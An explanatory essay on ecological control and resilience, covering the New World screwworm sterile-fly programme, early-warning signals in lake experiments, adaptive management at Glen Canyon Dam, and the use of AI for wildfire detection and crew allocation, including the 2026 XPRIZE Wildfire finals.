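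More recent work has cast doubt on some familiar examples of two stable states. Shallow lakes are the textbook case, but *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns in shallow lake chlorophyll-a* (2023) found no sign of two stable states in records from hundreds of lakes in Denmark and the United States. It also cites a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water, very few of which met strict criteria.

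An abrupt change alone does not prove that an ecosystem has crossed a threshold. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) also requires a gradual change in the underlying pressure, feedbacks that drive the shift, separate clusters of values, and hysteresis. *Clustered warming tolerances and the nonlinear risks of biodiversity loss* (2025) explains that many species can disappear at almost the same time just because they tolerate similar temperatures. In that case, the risk should stop growing once warming stops, whereas feedbacks can prevent an ecosystem from recovering.

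Longer records give Holling more support. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* (2021) introduces studies, many of them based on sediments, that found several past reorganisations of ecosystems. After a marine heatwave in the Seychelles, some coral reefs were able to recover while others became dominated by seaweed, according to *Insights Into Ecology, Evolution and Global Change Responses From Very Long‐Term Studies* (2025). One of the seaweed reefs returned to coral after a second heatwave about 20 years later, so even a clear shift may not be permanent.

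Some ecosystems have thresholds, but researchers have to establish this case by case. Control can also damage ecosystems that respond gradually, as it did in German spruce forests. Gradual damage is less likely to be a surprise, and easing the control is more likely to reverse it.

### The screwworm and the sterile fly

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, where its larvae eat the living flesh. In the 1950s, the US Department of Agriculture began to fight it by breeding flies, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them in infested areas. A wild female mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she has no offspring.

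The USDA entomologist Edward Knipling worked out why this could eliminate the fly. In a simple version, N wild flies multiply by a factor R in each generation, and managers release S sterile flies per generation. Only a share N/(N + S) of matings are fertile, so the next generation numbers

N′ = R·N·N/(N + S)

Suppose a million wild flies would multiply fivefold each generation, and managers release 9 million sterile flies per generation. The wild population falls to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500 and 50, and is effectively zero by the fifth generation. An insecticide that killed 90 per cent of each generation would also halve the population at first, but would leave about 31,000 flies after five generations. Sterile flies work better as the pest becomes rarer because the ratio of sterile to wild flies rises.

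The population shrinks only if N is less than S/(R − 1), which is 2.25 million in this example. A steady supply of sterile flies therefore makes the absence of screwworms a stable state, and the threshold is proportional to the supply. Without sterile flies, a few fertile arrivals can start a new population.

The United States declared the fly eradicated in 1966, although more kept arriving from Mexico. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* (2026) reports that confirmed cases rose from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972. The programme recovered, and by the early 1980s the United States no longer had an established population. It then worked with its neighbours to push the fly south through Mexico and Central America, reaching eastern Panama in the 2000s. The continent is narrow there, so regular releases of sterile flies could keep out the South American population far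 more cheaply than a barrier along the US–Mexico border.

In 2023 the fly broke through, and it has since spread through every country in Central America and into Mexico. Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, reports over 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people there by October 2026. The USDA confirmed the first US case of the outbreak on 3 June 2026, in a Texas calf.

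At first, the US response to New World screwworm seemed to be working. Cases fell from 30 in June to 14 in July and 4 in August, and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins contrasted these figures with predictions that the fly would decimate American herds. But the total reached 116 by 6 November and 128 by 12 November (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). Cases rose in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona during November, and the authorities restricted livestock movements (Kylene Scott, 2026, *More New World screwworm cases are detected*). No one had become infected within the United States by early November.

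A hundred or so cases is still a small outbreak, but the number can grow quickly, as it did in 1972. The count may be too low, because ranchers may not report every case and wild animals can carry the larvae unnoticed. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that a shortage of sterile flies was still hampering the response at the end of November.

### Pathology or neglect?

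The screwworm programme fits the institutional part of Holling and Meffe's argument well. It released 500 million sterile flies a week in the 1960s and 1970s. The plants later closed, and by the time of the new outbreak a single plant in Panama was producing about 100 million a week. David Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the programme, attributed the closures to "somewhat overconfidence" (premise 5). Ranchers had come to depend on the fly's absence (premise 6), and governments responded to its return by opening a new plant in Mexico and planning more production (premise 8).

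The ecological part of the pathology fits screwworm control poorly. Fuel builds up in a forest while crews put out fires, but screwworms do not build up while they are absent. A few flies arriving in Texas today should multiply about as fast as they would have in 1985. However, Texas has more deer than in the 1950s, partly because screwworms no longer kill the fawns, and few ranchers have experience treating infested wounds. These changes could make an outbreak worse, but they did not cause the breach in Panama.

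The loss of production capacity mattered more. In the example above, cutting the supply of sterile flies to a fifth lowers the threshold from 2.25 million wild flies to 450,000. A million wild flies would then grow to about 1.8 million in the next generation instead of falling to half a million. The fly-free state had therefore lost resilience because managers had weakened the control, not because control had suppressed natural variation.

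Neglect is the better explanation, although it is probably incomplete. The Panama plant never stopped working, and the barrier had held for well over a decade using the same kind of technique. Saltman (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US*, links the comeback to organised crime. Smugglers can truck infested cattle past inspectors, carrying the fly much further than it would travel on its own. Releasing more sterile flies may be only part of the remedy. Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, says the federal response relies too heavily on an "ineffective approach" (Flynn, 2026, *Sunday Edition*).

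The case also shows that when control has to be continuous, as it does with pumps, dikes and sterile flies, a complacent agency can do serious harm even if the ecosystem has no hidden damage.

The programme was still a very good investment. In the 1990s, the USDA estimated that the fly's absence was worth nearly $800 million a year to American livestock producers. At that rate, the benefit over four decades exceeds $30 billion, not counting the benefits to Mexico and Central America. The barrier cost about $15 million a year. KSL cites an estimate that the present outbreak could do $2.5 billion of damage in the US Southwest, so more than ten such outbreaks would be needed to cancel the benefit. Even if the fly returned permanently, ranchers would be roughly where they were before the programme began.

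### Which kinds of control last

The most important difference between control that lasts and control that fails seems to be accumulation. Suppose better management makes a system of control fail every 50 years instead of every 10. The table shows the average yearly damage if each failure after 10 years does 100 units of damage.

| Damage from each failure | Failure every 10 years | Failure every 50 years |
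|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10 | 2 |
| Grows in proportion to the time since the last failure | 10 | 10 |
| Grows with the square of that time | 10 | 50 |

More reliable control reduces the damage when nothing accumulates, but increases the average damage when the hazard grows quickly. The screwworm case is close to the first row, and fire suppression in a dry pine forest can resemble the third while fuel keeps building up. New Brunswick's early intervention against the budworm may belong in any of the three rows, depending on how the maturing forest changes the threshold.

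Managers can sometimes escape the problem by removing the target completely. Vets eradicated rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and their wild relatives, and declared the world free of it in 2011. No virus remains in the wild, so it cannot spread back if border controls lapse. In the Serengeti, vaccinating cattle against rinderpest let wildebeest increase from about 250,000 to more than a million. They ate much of the grass that had fuelled wildfires, and trees spread. The ecosystem changed greatly but did not collapse. The screwworm still lives in South America, so the countries to the north need a permanent barrier. Eradication is not an option for fires and floods, because nobody can eliminate lightning or heavy rain.

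The harm from a lapse also depends on whether managers can regain control. They regained it after the screwworm outbreak of 1972, and again after the fly appeared in the Florida Keys in 2016. There it killed more than a hundred endangered Key deer, but sterile flies eliminated it within months. Managers may not be able to restore a pine forest that turns into shrubland after a severe fire. Speed also matters, because a screwworm population that multiplies fivefold in each generation is 125 times as large after three generations of delay.

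Finally, control needs steady funding even when the danger is out of sight. Dutch water boards have their own taxes and legal standards for this purpose. The screwworm programme kept its barrier but lost its reserve. If a spare plant had cost $50 million a year, it would have paid for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $2.5 billion outbreak by two percentage points. But officials would have had to defend the expense for decades to people who had never seen a screwworm.

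## What control hides from the manager

Screwworm control had worked for decades, so when the screwworm returned to Texas, few ranchers knew how to treat an infested wound. Agencies that keep an ecosystem within a narrow range lose knowledge in a similar way. They see how it behaves only inside that range, so they have little evidence about what would happen if conditions or policies changed.

### Learning from a narrow record

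Suppose the operator of a sewage plant wants to know how much algae a lake gains from each extra tonne of phosphorus. The operator plots yearly algae against yearly phosphorus discharge and fits a straight line, whose slope is the estimated effect. The typical error of the slope is approximately

σ / (√n × s)

where σ is the noise (the variation in algae that phosphorus does not explain), n is the number of years, and s is the spread of the discharges, measured as their standard deviation.

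Suppose each tonne of phosphorus adds 1 unit of algae, and the noise in the algae data is 10 units. If the discharges have a spread of 5 tonnes, 25 years of data give an estimate of the effect with a typical error of 0.4, small enough to show that phosphorus matters. If the operator has kept the discharge almost constant, with a spread of half a tonne, the error is 4, and there is a 40 per cent chance that phosphorus will appear to reduce algae. With a tenth of the spread, the same precision requires 100 times as much data, or 2,500 years. Even then, the operator would learn nothing about a threshold outside the range of past discharges.

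Constant correction can also hide its own effect completely. With a good thermostat, a furnace burns more fuel on cold days and keeps the house at 20°C. Anyone who compared daily fuel use with indoor temperature would find no relationship and might conclude that the heating does nothing. New Brunswick's spraying records have a similar flaw, because managers sprayed most when budworm were most numerous.

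### The dual control problem

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described a problem he called dual control. Every action controls a system and also reveals something about how it works, but the action that controls it best today may reveal very little.

Suppose an action of size u produces a result of b × u plus noise, and the manager wants the result to equal a target T. The manager does not know b exactly, but has a best estimate m with a variance of V. The expected squared distance from the target is

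(mu − T)² + Vu² + σ²

The middle term grows with the size of the action, because a large action multiplies any error about b. A manager who cares only about today's result should therefore choose

u = mT / (m² + V)

With a target of 10 and an estimate of 1 for b, the action is 10 if the manager is certain about b, 5 if V is 1, and 2 if V is 4. The information gained grows with the square of the action, so caution slows learning most for the managers who are least certain about b. An action of 2 yields one twenty-fifth as much information as an action of 10.

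A manager who also cares about later results should act more boldly at first. Calculating exactly how boldly requires considering everything each action might reveal and every later decision that could depend on what it reveals. This is feasible only for small problems, so engineers usually approximate, for example by adding small deliberate disturbances.

Bold action is harder to justify in an ecosystem with two stable states, since the most informative experiment may push the ecosystem across the threshold between them. Managers can reduce the danger by experimenting on one lake out of many. But precautionary rules, which restrict managers to actions that have worked before, suppress learning, as Carpenter and colleagues point out in their 2015 paper on safe operating spaces.

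### How control erases a warning

Ecosystems often recover from shocks more slowly near a threshold. The effects of each shock then last long enough for later ones to add to them, so fluctuations grow and successive readings become more alike. Ecologists measure this similarity as autocorrelation, which is near 0 when successive readings are unrelated and near 1 when they are almost the same. Rising variance and autocorrelation can therefore be early-warning signals of a threshold.

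If a fraction a of any departure from the average remains a year later, and new shocks have a variance of 1, the system's variance without control is 1/(1 − a²). If a manager cancels the persistent part of every departure, as in the earlier fishery example, the variance is 1 and the autocorrelation is 0, however slowly the system would recover on its own.

| Share remaining after a year | Variance without control | Variance with control | Typical yearly correction |
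|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 1 | 0.95 |

Real managers do not know a exactly. But if a manager kept making the correction suited to when a is 50 per cent, while its true value rose to 95 per cent, they would see the variance rise only from 1 to 1.25.

Tracking its own effort may help an agency notice a change that is no longer visible in the ecosystem. In the last column of the table, the corrections nearly double in size as recovery slows. The area that New Brunswick has to spray each year is one measure of such effort.

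### Experiments on whole lakes

Work on the budworm helped inspire the search for warning signals. According to a news release from UW–Madison, computer models of outbreaks seemed to show odd blips just before an outbreak. The economist William Brock used bifurcation theory, the mathematics of how stable states appear and disappear, to show that the blips were a warning.

Researchers then tested the idea on small lakes. *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) describes two approaches, adding predators and adding nutrients.

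*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in a lake dominated by small fish that eat plankton. The lake held 39 adult largemouth bass at the start, and the researchers added 42 more in 2008 and 2009. The bass produced more than 1,200 young in 2009. The small fish gathered in shoals and then became scarce, larger water fleas became more common, and the amount of algae swung widely. By August 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring one that bass already dominated.

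Floating sensors recorded algal pigment every five minutes. More than a year before the change was complete, its variance had risen, recovery from small disturbances had at times almost stopped, and the swings had shifted towards longer periods. The neighbouring lake, which had the same weather, did not show this pattern. But the warnings came after the food web had begun to change, and Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the change.

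*Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes an experiment, led by Michael Pace, that used early warning signals to reverse an algal bloom. The researchers gradually added nutrients to one lake, continuously enriched a second and left a third alone. They stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when its warning signals crossed limits chosen in advance. UVA Today's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* reports that the signals appeared more than two weeks before the bloom. Algae in the first lake soon fell to about the level in the untreated lake, while a large bloom formed in the second lake, which still received nutrients.

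This is good evidence that managers can act on a warning, but the researchers had an unusual advantage because they supplied the nutrients and could stop at once. By contrast, phosphorus stored in farm soils would keep washing into a lake for years. The quick recovery also suggests the lake had not entered a second stable state, so the experiment does not show that a warning can prevent that kind of shift. Pace thought reducing nutrients from the start would be better than waiting for a warning.

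### False alarms and faulty data

*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports on six whole-lake enrichments, five of which led to blooms. In all but one case, at least one warning signal preceded the peak, by between 1 and 61 days. A manager could cut a sewage discharge with two months' notice, but could only warn swimmers with one day's.

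Some warning signals are more useful than others. In *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, alarms based on rising standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when researchers were pushing a lake towards a bloom as when they were not. Alarms based on autocorrelation were no more frequent when researchers were pushing the lake than when they were not. Differences between places within the lake also gave little or no warning, although Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, had found that such differences revealed an approaching bloom.

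When blooms are rare, most alarms can be false even if an alarm is five times as likely in a lake heading for a bloom as in one that isn't. If only one lake in 20 is heading for a bloom, for example, about four out of five alarms will be false.

Early warning signals have performed worse on ordinary monitoring data than in the experiments. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* examined plankton records from nine lakes, averaged by month and by year. Most of the indicators predicted abrupt changes no better than chance. Combining several species helped slightly, and a machine-learning model did poorly. Only 4 of the 18 records of total plant or animal plankton met the researchers' criteria for a shift between stable states, so many of the changes may have been of a kind that gives no warning.

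Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that a system may also tip without slowing down first, if a large shock pushes it over a distant threshold or conditions change faster than it can adjust. Conversely, the signals can precede gradual changes that involve no threshold.

Analysts often estimate the speed of recovery from both variance and autocorrelation, and trust the result more if the two estimates agree. In *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*, Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that missing data weakened this agreement, and that removing just 1 per cent of readings visibly distorted it. A single missing reading removes one value from the variance calculation but two pairs of neighbouring values from the autocorrelation. Clouds leave many gaps in satellite records of tropical forests, which may explain why the estimates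 agree less well there.

Outliers are more dangerous because they can make an ecosystem look safer. Suppose 100 readings have a standard deviation of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.9. If a faulty sensor makes one reading 10 units too high, the variance roughly doubles while the covariance between successive readings hardly changes. The estimated autocorrelation therefore falls to about 0.45, and the ecosystem appears to recover much faster than it does. An agency that cuts its monitoring budget after years of success, as Holling and Meffe predict in premise 5 of their argument, will probably have more gaps in its data and fewer people checking for such errors.

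### The golden rule in a changing climate

A manager who cannot count on a warning can instead follow Holling and Meffe's golden rule, which is to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. This also gives managers a more varied record to learn from.

Managers then have to decide which variation is natural and which is critical. Landres, Morgan and Swanson (1999), in *Overview of the Use of Natural Variability Concepts in Managing Ecological Systems*, argue that approximating past conditions should sustain many species, including those ecologists know little about, and should cost less than maintaining conditions the site does not favour. They warn against using the same historical period for every ecosystem. Planners in the interior Columbia Basin, for example, used the past 2,000 years because vegetation, climate and Native American land use had been in rough balance.

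The full range of past conditions is also a poor target. Suppose fires burned between 2 and 8 per cent of a forest in each of 49 decades, and 60 per cent in one. A plan to burn 40 per cent every decade would stay within the historical range, even though the forest has never burned that heavily decade after decade. Managers need to know how often events of each size occurred, and in what order.

Climate change makes the rule harder to apply. A fire pattern that suited a pine forest in 1800 may now kill it if summers have become too hot for seedlings. Landres and colleagues acknowledge that old records lose relevance when the climate or the mix of species has changed drastically. They still consider the past one of the best available guides to how an ecosystem works, and they use it to inform the goals that managers and the public choose.

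*The Shape of Ecosystem Management to Come* (Seidl, 2014) recommends that managers anticipate the changes they can predict and know how to handle, and build resilience against the rest. In a warming forest, they might plant drought-tolerant trees and thin crowded stands so that each tree gets more water. They would also keep a mixture of species, because nobody can predict the local climate or the next pest precisely.

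This is a sensible revision of the golden rule, but part of the rule's appeal was that preserving past variation takes relatively little theory. To decide which parts of the past still matter, a manager needs a model of the ecosystem, and that model may be wrong.

### Adaptive management and its record

Adaptive management treats policies as experiments, so managers can find out where their models are wrong. Holling and the fisheries ecologist Carl Walters developed it with colleagues in the 1970s. In the active form, managers deliberately vary a policy, for example by closing some fishing grounds and leaving similar ones open. In the passive form, they learn from existing records, which is cheaper but leaves them with the problems of narrow data and constant correction.

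Comparisons are important because agencies often act when conditions are worst. If a catch fluctuates randomly around 100 tonnes, it will probably rise after a 60-tonne year even if new rules have no effect. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, calls the false lessons people draw from such coincidences "superstitious learning".

Lee's best example of success is a fishery off north-western Australia, where valuable bottom-dwelling fish had declined. Keith Sainsbury set out four possible explanations and calculated that an experiment to distinguish between them could quadruple the expected value of the catch. Managers opened some areas to trawling and closed others. The results favoured the explanation that trawl nets were destroying the seabed habitat the fish needed, and the managers changed the rules. The process took about a decade.

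Few programmes have got that far. Lee, a social scientist who had tried to use the method as a decision-maker, concluded that it had been more influential as an idea than in practice. A regional council in the Columbia River basin adopted it in 1984 to help salmon, but lawsuits over endangered species diverted the effort before most of the experiments could take place.

Walters reported in 1997 that only 7 of the 25 river and coastal planning exercises he had joined led to large experiments, and only 2 of those were well designed. In 2007 he reviewed more than 100 cases and found that most never reached the experimental stage. He attributed this to a lack of monitoring funds, officials who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead such complicated work. Martin Westgate and colleagues (2013) found 1,336 articles on adaptive management of ecosystems, which described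 only 54 projects that claimed to practise it. Only 13 of those projects had published monitoring data to support the claim.

The timing of losses and gains helps explain this. Suppose a fishery yields 20 tonnes a year, and halving the catch for five years has a 40 per cent chance of raising the yield to 30 tonnes a year from then on. Otherwise the yield would return to 20. Over 30 years, the experiment yields 650 tonnes on average, compared with 600 without it. Over 10 years, it yields an average of only 170 tonnes, compared with 200, and it takes 17.5 years for the average total to catch up. Few officials stay in their jobs that long, and a fishing family may be unable to wait.

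Learning can also threaten people who benefit from uncertainty. Lee notes that an experiment may reveal that a manager's policy has failed or show whose interests it serves. Opponents who fear the answer can obstruct the work until nobody can interpret the results. Lee therefore recommends that the parties agree on an experiment's questions before it begins. He also argues that managers do not need laboratory standards of proof, since a conclusion that is more likely right than wrong can be good enough when delay is harmful.

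Adaptive management has a more basic limit in the ecosystems where the pathology is most serious. Seidl points out that it works well when managers can update their policy faster than conditions change. But a rare, abrupt event may leave no time to adapt, and a forest takes about a century to respond fully to a change in policy.

### Floods from Glen Canyon Dam

The best-known programme concerns the Colorado River, which Glen Canyon Dam has held back just upstream of the Grand Canyon since 1963. Before then, a typical spring flood peaked at about 2,400 cubic metres per second and carried large amounts of sand. The sand settled in bars along the banks, which served as campsites and sheltered native fish. The reservoir now traps nearly all the sand from upstream, and the clear water released from the dam erodes the bars.

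In 1996 the dam's operators released about 1,270 cubic metres per second for a week to rebuild the sandbars. Researchers had expected the flood to lift sand that tributaries had deposited on the riverbed over several years. The bars grew taller, but much of the new sand came from the lower parts of existing bars, and much of the gain soon washed away. The researchers learned that ordinary dam releases usually carry tributary sand downstream within months, so a flood has to come soon after tributaries deliver new sand.

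The operators released floods in 2004 and 2008 after tributaries had brought in more sand. Under a plan adopted in 2012, they could release one whenever enough sand had accumulated, and by 2023 they had released nine in all. Many sandbars grew after each flood and then eroded again, so the canyon needs repeated floods to keep them.

The 2008 flood also greatly improved the survival of young rainbow trout, an introduced fish that eats young humpback chub, a threatened native species. A spring flood can therefore help the sandbars while harming a fish that managers also want to protect.

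Researchers have learned things from the programme that they could not learn from decades of steadier flows, but it has not restored the old river. Each flood also costs money, because some of the water bypasses the turbines. After the 2023 flood, inspectors found damage in the bypass pipes. Drought had also lowered the reservoir so far that warmer surface water was passing through the dam. The warmer water helped smallmouth bass, another introduced predator, to breed downstream. In 2024 the operators released colder water through the bypass pipes, and surveys found no sign that the bass had bred successfully that year. Researchers have no identical canyon under a different policy to compare this one with.

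### Is a planned flood still control?

A planned flood or a prescribed fire is still control, because managers choose its timing and size. But it departs from command and control in Holling and Meffe's sense, since the aim is no longer a constant flow or a forest that never burns. Lee finds it paradoxical to cultivate an ecosystem in order to keep it wild, and suggests treating the task as managing the people who use the ecosystem.

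Planned variation is usually narrower than natural variation. The 1996 flood was about half as large as a typical spring flood before the dam. Crews generally light prescribed fires in mild weather, which suits ponderosa pine but does little for plants that need intense heat to release their seeds. Landres and colleagues note that bringing back severe fires may cause unacceptable social harm even where such fires are natural.

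Planned variation can also become so routine that managers learn little from it. Six of the nine floods at Glen Canyon took place in November, so managers have only three from which to learn about floods in spring, the river's natural flood season. Managers at Illilouette Creek, in Yosemite, gave up more control. Lightning determined where and when fires started, so they could learn from a wider range of conditions.

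A planned disturbance also happens only if managers choose to carry it out. In 2021 tributaries delivered plenty of sand to the Grand Canyon, but officials decided against a flood because the reservoir was too low. Dam operators cannot prevent every unplanned flood, either. In 1983 heavy snowmelt filled the reservoir and forced them to release about 2,750 cubic metres per second, more than twice the flow of the 1996 experiment.

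## AI in wildfire detection and suppression

Some mild fires have escaped suppression only because nobody noticed them in time. AI will probably make this rarer, since agencies use it mainly to find fires sooner. *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) quotes Jason Fallon, who is in charge of wildfire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, as saying that AI is already part of monitoring, detection and information sharing across the country.

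### Cameras and satellites

California has one of the largest camera networks, ALERTCalifornia, with more than 1,000 cameras on towers and hilltops. Software scans the images for smoke and alerts a command centre, where staff check the picture before they send anyone. In the summer of 2023, soon after the state fire agency began to test the software, a camera picked up a fire in the Cleveland National Forest at 3 a.m. The alert reached a fire captain, who called in about 60 firefighters. They put the fire out within 45 minutes. Reuters reported that in its first two months, the software had identified 77 fires before anyone phoned them in.

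Satellites cover places that cameras cannot. American weather satellites scan the whole country every five minutes, but each pixel in their heat images is about 2 kilometres across, so a small fire may not stand out. Satellites in lower orbits capture more detail but pass over any one place only a few times a day. Fallon says AI helps staff work through satellite data and "separate noise from reality".

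Kinshuk Govil and colleagues (2020) tested smoke-detection software on cameras in southern California. The software usually found a fire within 15 minutes of ignition and gave less than one false alarm per camera per day. Even at that low rate, false alarms add up across a large network. If 1,000 cameras each gave one every two days, staff would have to dismiss 500 a day, while California has only about 20 wildfires on an average day. Newer software may do better, but agencies still need people to check the alerts.

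### Does faster detection make fires smaller?

Good evidence on whether early alerts lead to smaller or less severe fires is still lacking, and counts of alerts do not measure either outcome. A fair test could compare similar districts that installed cameras in different years, but it would have to account for weather and the number of crews available. National totals are little help because they also depend on the weather. By early September 2026, the United States had passed its ten-year average for both the number of fires and the area burned, in an exceptionally dry year.

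The benefit of an early alert depends on how fast the fire spreads. If a fire grows outwards in a circle at a steady speed, its area is proportional to the square of the time since ignition. Crews who reach it after 10 minutes instead of 40 therefore face a fire one-sixteenth the area.

| Speed of spread | Area after 10 minutes | Area after 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre a minute | 0.03 hectares | 0.5 hectares |
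| 20 metres a minute | 13 hectares | 201 hectares |

A ground crew could probably put out the slow fire after either delay. The fast fire covers 13 hectares after 10 minutes, which is already too big for a small drone, but a crew would much rather face that than the 201 hectares it covers after 40. Early detection matters most for fires between these extremes, which crews can stop after 10 minutes but not after 40.

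American crews already stop nearly all fires while they are small, so faster detection can hardly raise that share. But stopping even a few of the fires that now escape could prevent a lot of damage.

### The XPRIZE Wildfire finals

XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs prize competitions, launched an $11 million wildfire competition in 2023. Its stated aim is to end destructive wildfires so that people can live safely alongside beneficial ones. One track tested detection from space. The other asked teams to find a high-risk fire within 1,000 square kilometres and put it out within 10 minutes, without human help and without disturbing decoy fires. XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* calls this four times as fast as the best current practice.

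The finals of the autonomous track took place near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) explains that each team had to watch the area for eight hours and respond to up to three controlled fires. Barbecues and campfires served as decoys, according to Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE*, and volunteers stood by to put out any fire the machines missed.

Only three teams took the test. Two of the five finalists chosen in January dropped out before the finals, one to concentrate on bringing its system to market. AURA Foresight, which combined two former semifinalist teams, took a vacant place a few weeks before the finals. Another of the original finalists, a partnership between high-school students and drone companies, travelled to Alaska but withdrew hours before its turn. It had already had to improvise a way of dropping water because the aviation regulator did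 not approve its original capsule.

| Team | How it detected fires | How it attacked them | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Infrared sensors on a tower and on aircraft | Drones dropping balls of fire retardant | $1.2 million, plus $1 million for detection |
| Dryad Networks | 170 solar-powered gas sensors, then a drone with an infrared camera | A drone carrying liquid | $800,000 |
| AURA Foresight | Cameras on raised platforms, then a drone with a thermal camera | Commercial drones carrying balloon-based loads | $500,000 |

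EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026) reports that all three teams passed the detection part of the test and two deployed their suppression drones, but none put the fire out completely in time.

Detection was also less reliable than this summary suggests. Anduril, a large American defence company, failed to detect its first two test fires. With less than two hours left, the judges let it choose whether to withdraw, demonstrate only its suppression drones or try again. It tried again and presumably found the third fire. One success in three attempts would show that the system can find a fire, but three attempts are too few to estimate how often it would. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent.

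Dryad Networks (2026) announced in July that its sensors had detected a small fire within minutes and that its drone had located and "attacked" it. Its chief executive, Carsten Brinkschulte, said that extinguishing fires before they become catastrophic was already a reality. The announcement did not say that the drone had put this fire out.

XPRIZE (2026) awarded $4.55 million on 23 September. XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions* divides the purse into $3.5 million for first place in each of the two tracks, $3 million for milestones and a $1 million bonus for accurate detection. If teams had won both first prizes and the bonus, the awards would have come to $8 million.

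Instead, the judges recognised partial progress by giving $2.5 million to the three autonomous teams and $1.05 million to five teams in the space track, according to the announcement reproduced by MyRadar (2026), one of the five. The bonus accounts for the remaining $1 million. Teams in the space track had been asked to detect all fires across an area larger than some countries within a minute, and the results revealed technical gaps that still prevent reliable real-time detection from orbit.

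### A campfire is not a useful wildfire

A system that puts out more fires sooner can't necessarily tell harmful fires from useful ones. The decoys tested only whether a system could recognise a wildfire. The University of Maryland's *Team Crossfire Continues to Build Autonomous Wildfire Suppression Systems Despite Semifinals Loss* describes how one semifinalist team trained an image model on 40,000 pictures to separate high-risk fires from decoys. A barbecue looks different from a burning forest, but a lightning fire that would clear fuel from a pine forest may look the same as one that will reach a town next week.

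To tell those two apart, a manager has to forecast what each will do, which depends on the weather over the coming weeks, the type of forest, the time since it last burned, and what lies downwind. The Dragon Bravo fire at the Grand Canyon seemed safe to confine for the first week, but then the wind rose.

The earlier example of the suppression bias shows why the difference matters. Without suppression, 800 hectares would burn in mild weather, and crews prevent 95 per cent of this burning. Another 200 hectares would burn in hot, windy weather, and crews prevent 20 per cent of that. In one scenario, AI raises these figures to 99 and 30 per cent. In another, managers use the same tools against dangerous fires but let half of the mild-weather burning go ahead.

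| Policy | Burned in mild weather (hectares) | Burned in hot weather (hectares) | Severely burned (hectares) | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews without AI | 40 | 160 | 100 | 50% |
| AI used against every fire | 8 | 140 | 85 | 57% |
| AI used selectively | 400 | 140 | 124 | 23% |

Attacking every fire leaves the smallest severely burned area this year. The selective policy lets another 39 hectares burn severely, but it also lets mild fire clear fuel from 360 hectares. It is the better policy only if that clearing saves more than 39 hectares from severe fire in later years. This is plausible in a dry pine forest. In chaparral, where fires are rarely mild and already come too often, attacking every fire would probably be better.

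### Choosing where to send crews

Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and colleagues are working on forecasts that could help with this choice. One model predicts, two weeks ahead, how several fires would develop under different levels of suppression, and a second recommends where to send crews. Boussioux told Falconer that the hard part is predicting "which fire is going to blow up". Fallon sees potential in the work but says nobody yet knows how much it will help.

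Forecasts like these could also identify fires that need no crew, but whether they would do so in practice depends on what the second model is built to minimise. For example, suppose one crew is available for two fires. It could reduce the area burned by a wind-driven fire from 1,000 hectares to 900, or the area burned by a mild fire from 300 hectares to 50. A model that minimises total burned area would send the crew to the mild fire, where it saves 250 hectares instead of 100. If severe burning makes up 60 per cent of the wind-driven fire and 10 per cent of the mild one, a model that minimises severe burning would send the crew to the wind-driven fire, where it saves 60 hectares from severe burning instead of 25. Minimising total burned area therefore reproduces the suppression bias without anyone intending it, because mild fires are the easiest to shrink.

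Training data are also a problem, because there are few records of how small fires develop when crews leave them alone. Predictions for unsuppressed fires are therefore likely to be the least reliable, but a manager would need them before letting a fire burn. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has similarly warned that scarce data on rare events limit AI's ability to forecast extreme fires.

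Fallon says that officials remain in control of strategy, and that a model may lack information, such as that people at the end of a road have no cars and need help to evacuate. But human control does not by itself mean that useful fires are left to burn, because the full-suppression policy of 2026 requires the same response to an alert about a mild fire in remote forest as to one about a dangerous fire.

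Financial incentives also favour suppression. XPRIZE rewarded teams for detecting a fire accurately and extinguishing it, and its rules had no category for wildfires that should be left to burn. One of the main sponsors is Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility whose power lines have started several destructive fires. A utility may have to pay for houses that a fire destroys, but it earns little or nothing when a mild fire clears fuel from a distant forest. The company is also the lead sponsor of the competition's next phase, a 12-to-15-month programme to help teams bring their systems into use.

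### Planning for more fire

AI can also help managers let more wildfires burn and set more prescribed burns. Christopher O'Connor, David Calkin and Matthew Thompson (2017) trained a machine-learning model on the edges of past wildfires to map where future ones could be stopped, such as along roads and ridges. Managers can use such maps before the fire season starts to decide where a fire could safely burn. BurnPro3D, a planning tool from the University of California San Diego, simulates a prescribed burn under different weather conditions and ignition patterns so that crews can compare the risks.

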